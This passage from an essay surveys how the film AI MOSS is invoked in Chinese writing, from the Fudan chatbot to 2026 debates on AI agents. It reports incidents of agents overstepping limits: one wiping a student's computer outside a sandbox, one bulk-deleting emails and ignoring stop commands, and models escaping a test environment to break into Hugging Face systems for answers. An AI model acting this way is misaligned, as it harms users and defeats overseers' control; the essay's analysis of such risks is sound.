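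The chatbot MOSS, named after the Chinese film character, had 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while ChatGPT had up to 175 billion. MOSS learned from about ten times as many English words as Chinese ones, so it was better at English. Zhang Qi, a core member of the team, said they opened it to the public mainly to collect real conversations that could improve it.

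The film can hardly have shaped the design. Lin (2023) reports in *Chinese chatbot to be made open source* that Qiu Xipeng, the professor in charge, and eight students started work at the end of 2022. On 19 January, three days before the film opened, a student typed a question in Chinese and got a correct answer in English. Less than 0.1 per cent of that version's training data was Chinese, and nobody had taught it to translate. Qiu was so excited that he lost sleep that night.

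Lin also writes that many people wondered whether the chatbot would make the film's character a reality. "I'm very optimistic," Qiu said. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lin defines as machine intelligence that can solve problems as well as a human, in perhaps five to ten years, and thought people would come to accept it as they accept search engines. Qiu was using the character as a measure of how capable a computer could become, and wasn't considering what it decides to do with its abilities. Viewers who had seen the mid-credits scene might have found his optimism alarming.

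Qiu said he had let his six-year-old daughter talk to MOSS, and that she chatted with it happily for a long time. The anecdote resembles the film's story of an engineer who puts his small daughter into 550W. Neither Lin nor SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) mentions the resemblance, and Qiu's point was only that MOSS was like a "smart kid", weak on facts but promising.

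Qiu wanted to make the model open source by the end of March so that smaller companies could use it to build customer-service bots, household devices and AI lawyers. According to SHINE, the servers could handle tens of thousands of users at most, and the team wanted the next version to improve on the model's worst answers, especially those in Chinese.

The name was borrowed for its appeal, and this seems to have worked. The chatbot trended on Weibo and drew more users than its servers could handle, though it is impossible to say how much of the excitement came from the film and how much from ChatGPT. Xu Yingjin, the Fudan philosopher who complains that science fiction films misrepresent AI, accepts that they also help the field by making it better known, which indirectly wins it commercial and official support. He is writing about films in general, but his own university's week of fame and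 the apology that followed fit both points.

### A passing mention in 2023

Other writers at the time mentioned MOSS mainly to introduce another topic. Yu (2023), in *Something about the Moon and the Earth in the movie*, an explainer for the state broadcaster CGTN, says that the AI "Moss" destroys the lunar engines and sends the Moon towards the Earth. The article then turns to physics and the Roche limit, the distance at which a larger body's gravity pulls a smaller one apart. The physics would be the same whatever destroyed the engines. Yu presents MOSS's role as fact, though the film leaves the cause of the explosion unclear. By then the theory that MOSS was responsible had evidently spread well beyond fan forums.

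The political commentator Deng Yuwen (2023), in *解构《流浪地球2》的意识形态密码*, pays more attention to MOSS. He describes AI and digital life, with 550W at the centre, as a hidden thread beneath the film's two big crises. But his interest is in the film's message about China. He connects that message to *tianxia*, "all under heaven", a Confucian idea of world order with China in the middle, and regards Xi Jinping's "community of common destiny for mankind" as its modern version. He links the space elevator crisis to an American-led plan to build arks, and the falling Moon to the Chinese-led plan to move the Earth.

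MOSS could have complicated this argument a lot. If it had a part in every crisis, as it claims, then a computer helped arrange the contest that China's plan wins, and the victory is weaker evidence of Chinese wisdom than Deng's reading suggests. But Deng can make his case about *tianxia* without settling what MOSS did.

### Defection and duty

The use of MOSS that would have the most serious consequences if anyone acted on it concerns military systems. The full title of *In "The Wandering Earth" Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?* adds that AI is advancing rapidly and that "intelligent command and control systems need early warning of rebellion". Commanders use command and control systems to give orders and keep track of their forces. MOSS is a natural example because it runs a station, controls its defences and decides whose authorization counts.

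The word "defection" probably comes from the first film, in which MOSS denies having defected. *“尽职”的边界* (2026), a commentary published on 18 October in the state-run Economic Daily, opens by quoting two lines. One is this denial, which translates roughly as "MOSS never defected, it was only faithfully carrying out authorised instructions." The other is the line about human rationality that film fans were quoting in 2019.

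The commentary, whose title means "The limits of 'doing one's duty'", introduces the two lines as MOSS's declarations of dutifulness. It describes MOSS as the computer responsible for the "fire seed" plan, the ark launch that van Vuren calls the Helios Project, and then turns to the people who gave the order. This is the servant reading of MOSS, in a national newspaper. The opening wouldn't work with the Terminator, because no one thinks it is too dutiful.

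MOSS's denial is also useful evidence about the first film, but it is weaker than it seems, because an AI that had rebelled would have every reason to say the same thing to an angry astronaut. The denial is more credible because it matches van Vuren's account of the launch.

The two texts imply different safeguards. The first calls for early warning of rebellion, which is a good answer to MOSS only if MOSS rebelled. If MOSS was following its orders, an alarm on the Navigator that sounded whenever the computer departed from them would have stayed silent while the station left and Makarov died. An alarm that sounded whenever the computer endangered its own side would have caught MOSS, but it would be a nuisance in an army, where commanders sometimes knowingly send people into danger and the computer is supposed to pass the order on. If MOSS was obedient, somebody would have had to check the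 order before the computer received it.

### AI agents in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese experts were arguing in public about software that acts on its own and exceeds its instructions. Li Xinling's China Youth Daily article *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) covers a discussion at that year's China National Computer Congress about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves using whatever tools they have access to. The article does not mention MOSS, although this is the debate in which one would most expect to find it.

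Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described a real incident in which a student told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off to prevent harm. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (Cui Shuang, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily report on a conference in Shanghai, takes its main example from February, when a company executive connected an agent to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. Because the task was long, the software compressed its record of the conversation to save space and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. The executive told it several times to stop, without immediate effect, and finally had to turn off the computer by hand.

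That resembles the scene with Liu Peiqiang and his bottle of vodka, but the cause is very different. MOSS knows what Liu wants and overrules him, while the email agent had lost the sentence that told it what its owner wanted. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, told the congress that people in his line of work never worry about how bad an agent is, because they find it clever but childish and very easily misled. If he is right about the agents of 2026, MOSS is a rather misleading picture of them, since it is hard to imagine anyone tricking MOSS with a cleverly worded email.

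One speaker at the congress proposed four limits for AI that fit MOSS better than anything else in the debate. An AI may make its own plans but not rewrite its ultimate goal, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not acquire more on its own, and use tools but not expand its own permissions.

In the mid-credits scene, MOSS probably breaks the first of these rules, depending on whether a plan to continue civilization without people is a new goal or a terrible way of reaching the old one. On the Navigator, though, MOSS might not have broken any of them if it was following authorised orders. The government set its goal and gave it control of the station, and if the orders covered locking out the crew, it never widened its own permissions. The growth of the 550 series wouldn't clearly break a rule either, because governments agreed to let the machines build thousands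 of engines. All four rules restrain an AI that takes more power than people have given it, so they help much less when people have given it too much power or a bad order.

Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, said that an AI agent can't bear legal responsibility, so it must ultimately fall on the people, organisations or platforms behind the agent. Under that rule, investigators in the film would look to the United Earth Government rather than MOSS. Yu also wants every agent to have a digital identity that others can check and trace.

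One Chinese journalist who did draw on fiction that summer used another of Liu Cixin's inventions. *AI失控，反噬开始* (He Yi, 2026), an essay in the magazine Nanfengchuang, discusses an internal test in which American models got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models had inferred that the answers to the test might be there. The essay treats this as a serious escalation but no proof that AI has "awakened".

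He Yi mainly criticizes American AI companies, arguing that they spread fear of an AI apocalypse and then present themselves as the rightful "Swordholder". In Liu's *Three-Body* novels, the Swordholder deters an alien enemy by holding a switch that would doom both worlds. This figure suits the argument better than MOSS because He Yi's complaint is that a handful of executives get to hold the switch.

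### How common a reference is it?

These examples suggest that MOSS is a recognisable reference but not a standard one. Even the Economic Daily commentary, which relies on the character, first explains that MOSS is an intelligent quantum computer in a science fiction film. This is weak evidence, since newspapers explain most things, but writers who mention Frankenstein rarely explain that he is a scientist in a novel. The two academic articles on recreating the dead with AI also do not use the film.

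A handful of articles is too small a sample to show how often Chinese articles about runaway AI mention MOSS. Even if one in five did, which would make it a very common reference, a reader who picked three at random would find no mention about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in twenty mention MOSS, the reader would need to read 59 randomly chosen articles and find no mention in any of them.

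Searching for the name has the opposite fault, because it finds the chatbot, the commentaries and the fan theories but misses everyone who wrote about the same dangers without thinking of the film. Technical papers on alignment would be a poor test either way, because a paper about training methods has little reason to cite a film, however well its authors know it. Commentary for general readers is a fairer test, though its writers can also choose examples from *The Matrix*, the Swordholder and a growing number of real accidents.

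### Liu Cixin and the film-makers

Liu Cixin's recent remarks on AI sound closer to MOSS than almost anything his fellow writers have said about the character. In the October 2026 interview reported by Chen, he said that the future may not belong to humans, because human intelligence and strength have limits and evolution prepared people for the Earth, not the universe. An AI doesn't have to breathe or keep warm, so it could presumably carry a civilization to places where people can't live.

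This is hard to reconcile with Marina Yue Zhang's interpretation of the second film, in which Liu believes that civilization doesn't exist without humanity. He appears to think that it could exist without humanity and be worth something. That doesn't make him an ally of MOSS, because saying that a future without humans would have meaning doesn't imply that anyone should bring it about. Liu still wants people to travel to Mars, the asteroid belt and the moons of Jupiter. He thinks that sending probes isn't enough, because human arrival has a significance of its own.

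Liu also does not think the outcome is settled. He said the idea that AI will suddenly surpass people and transform every political and economic system may be oversimplified. In his view, people still have options, and AI may develop alongside brain-computer interfaces and other ways of merging with machines. "If we cannot beat it, we can join it," he said. But if AI leaps ahead while people stay as they are, he thinks AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first question. Joining AI sounds more like the film's Digital Life Project than like either side of the fight on the Navigator, though Liu was talking about living people changing, while the project makes copies of people.

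The people making the third film have said more about how AI affects their work than about its future. 中国电影报道 reported Wang Hongwei as saying that the film's ideas about AI are developing alongside the industry, but he didn't explain in that remark what those ideas are.

Ye Junce, one of the writers credited with *The Wandering Earth*, has been more specific about his own methods. Xie Tao (2026) interviewed him for National Business Daily, in *《流浪地球》编剧叶俊策*, while he was in Chengdu promoting a training camp on film development with AI. Ye says AI is good at asking follow-up questions, listing every possibility and optimising, but bad at starting from nothing and at complex, many-sided judgements. His studio therefore leaves the judgement to people and uses AI to assist. It says a feature script typically takes four to six months, or three if the client is decisive.

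Ye was talking about screenplays, and nothing in the interview connects him with the third film. But his division of labour between listing options and choosing one is roughly what breaks down aboard the Navigator, where the computer does both. A studio can reject a bad draft by throwing it away, whereas Liu Peiqiang had to burn the computer to reject its choice.
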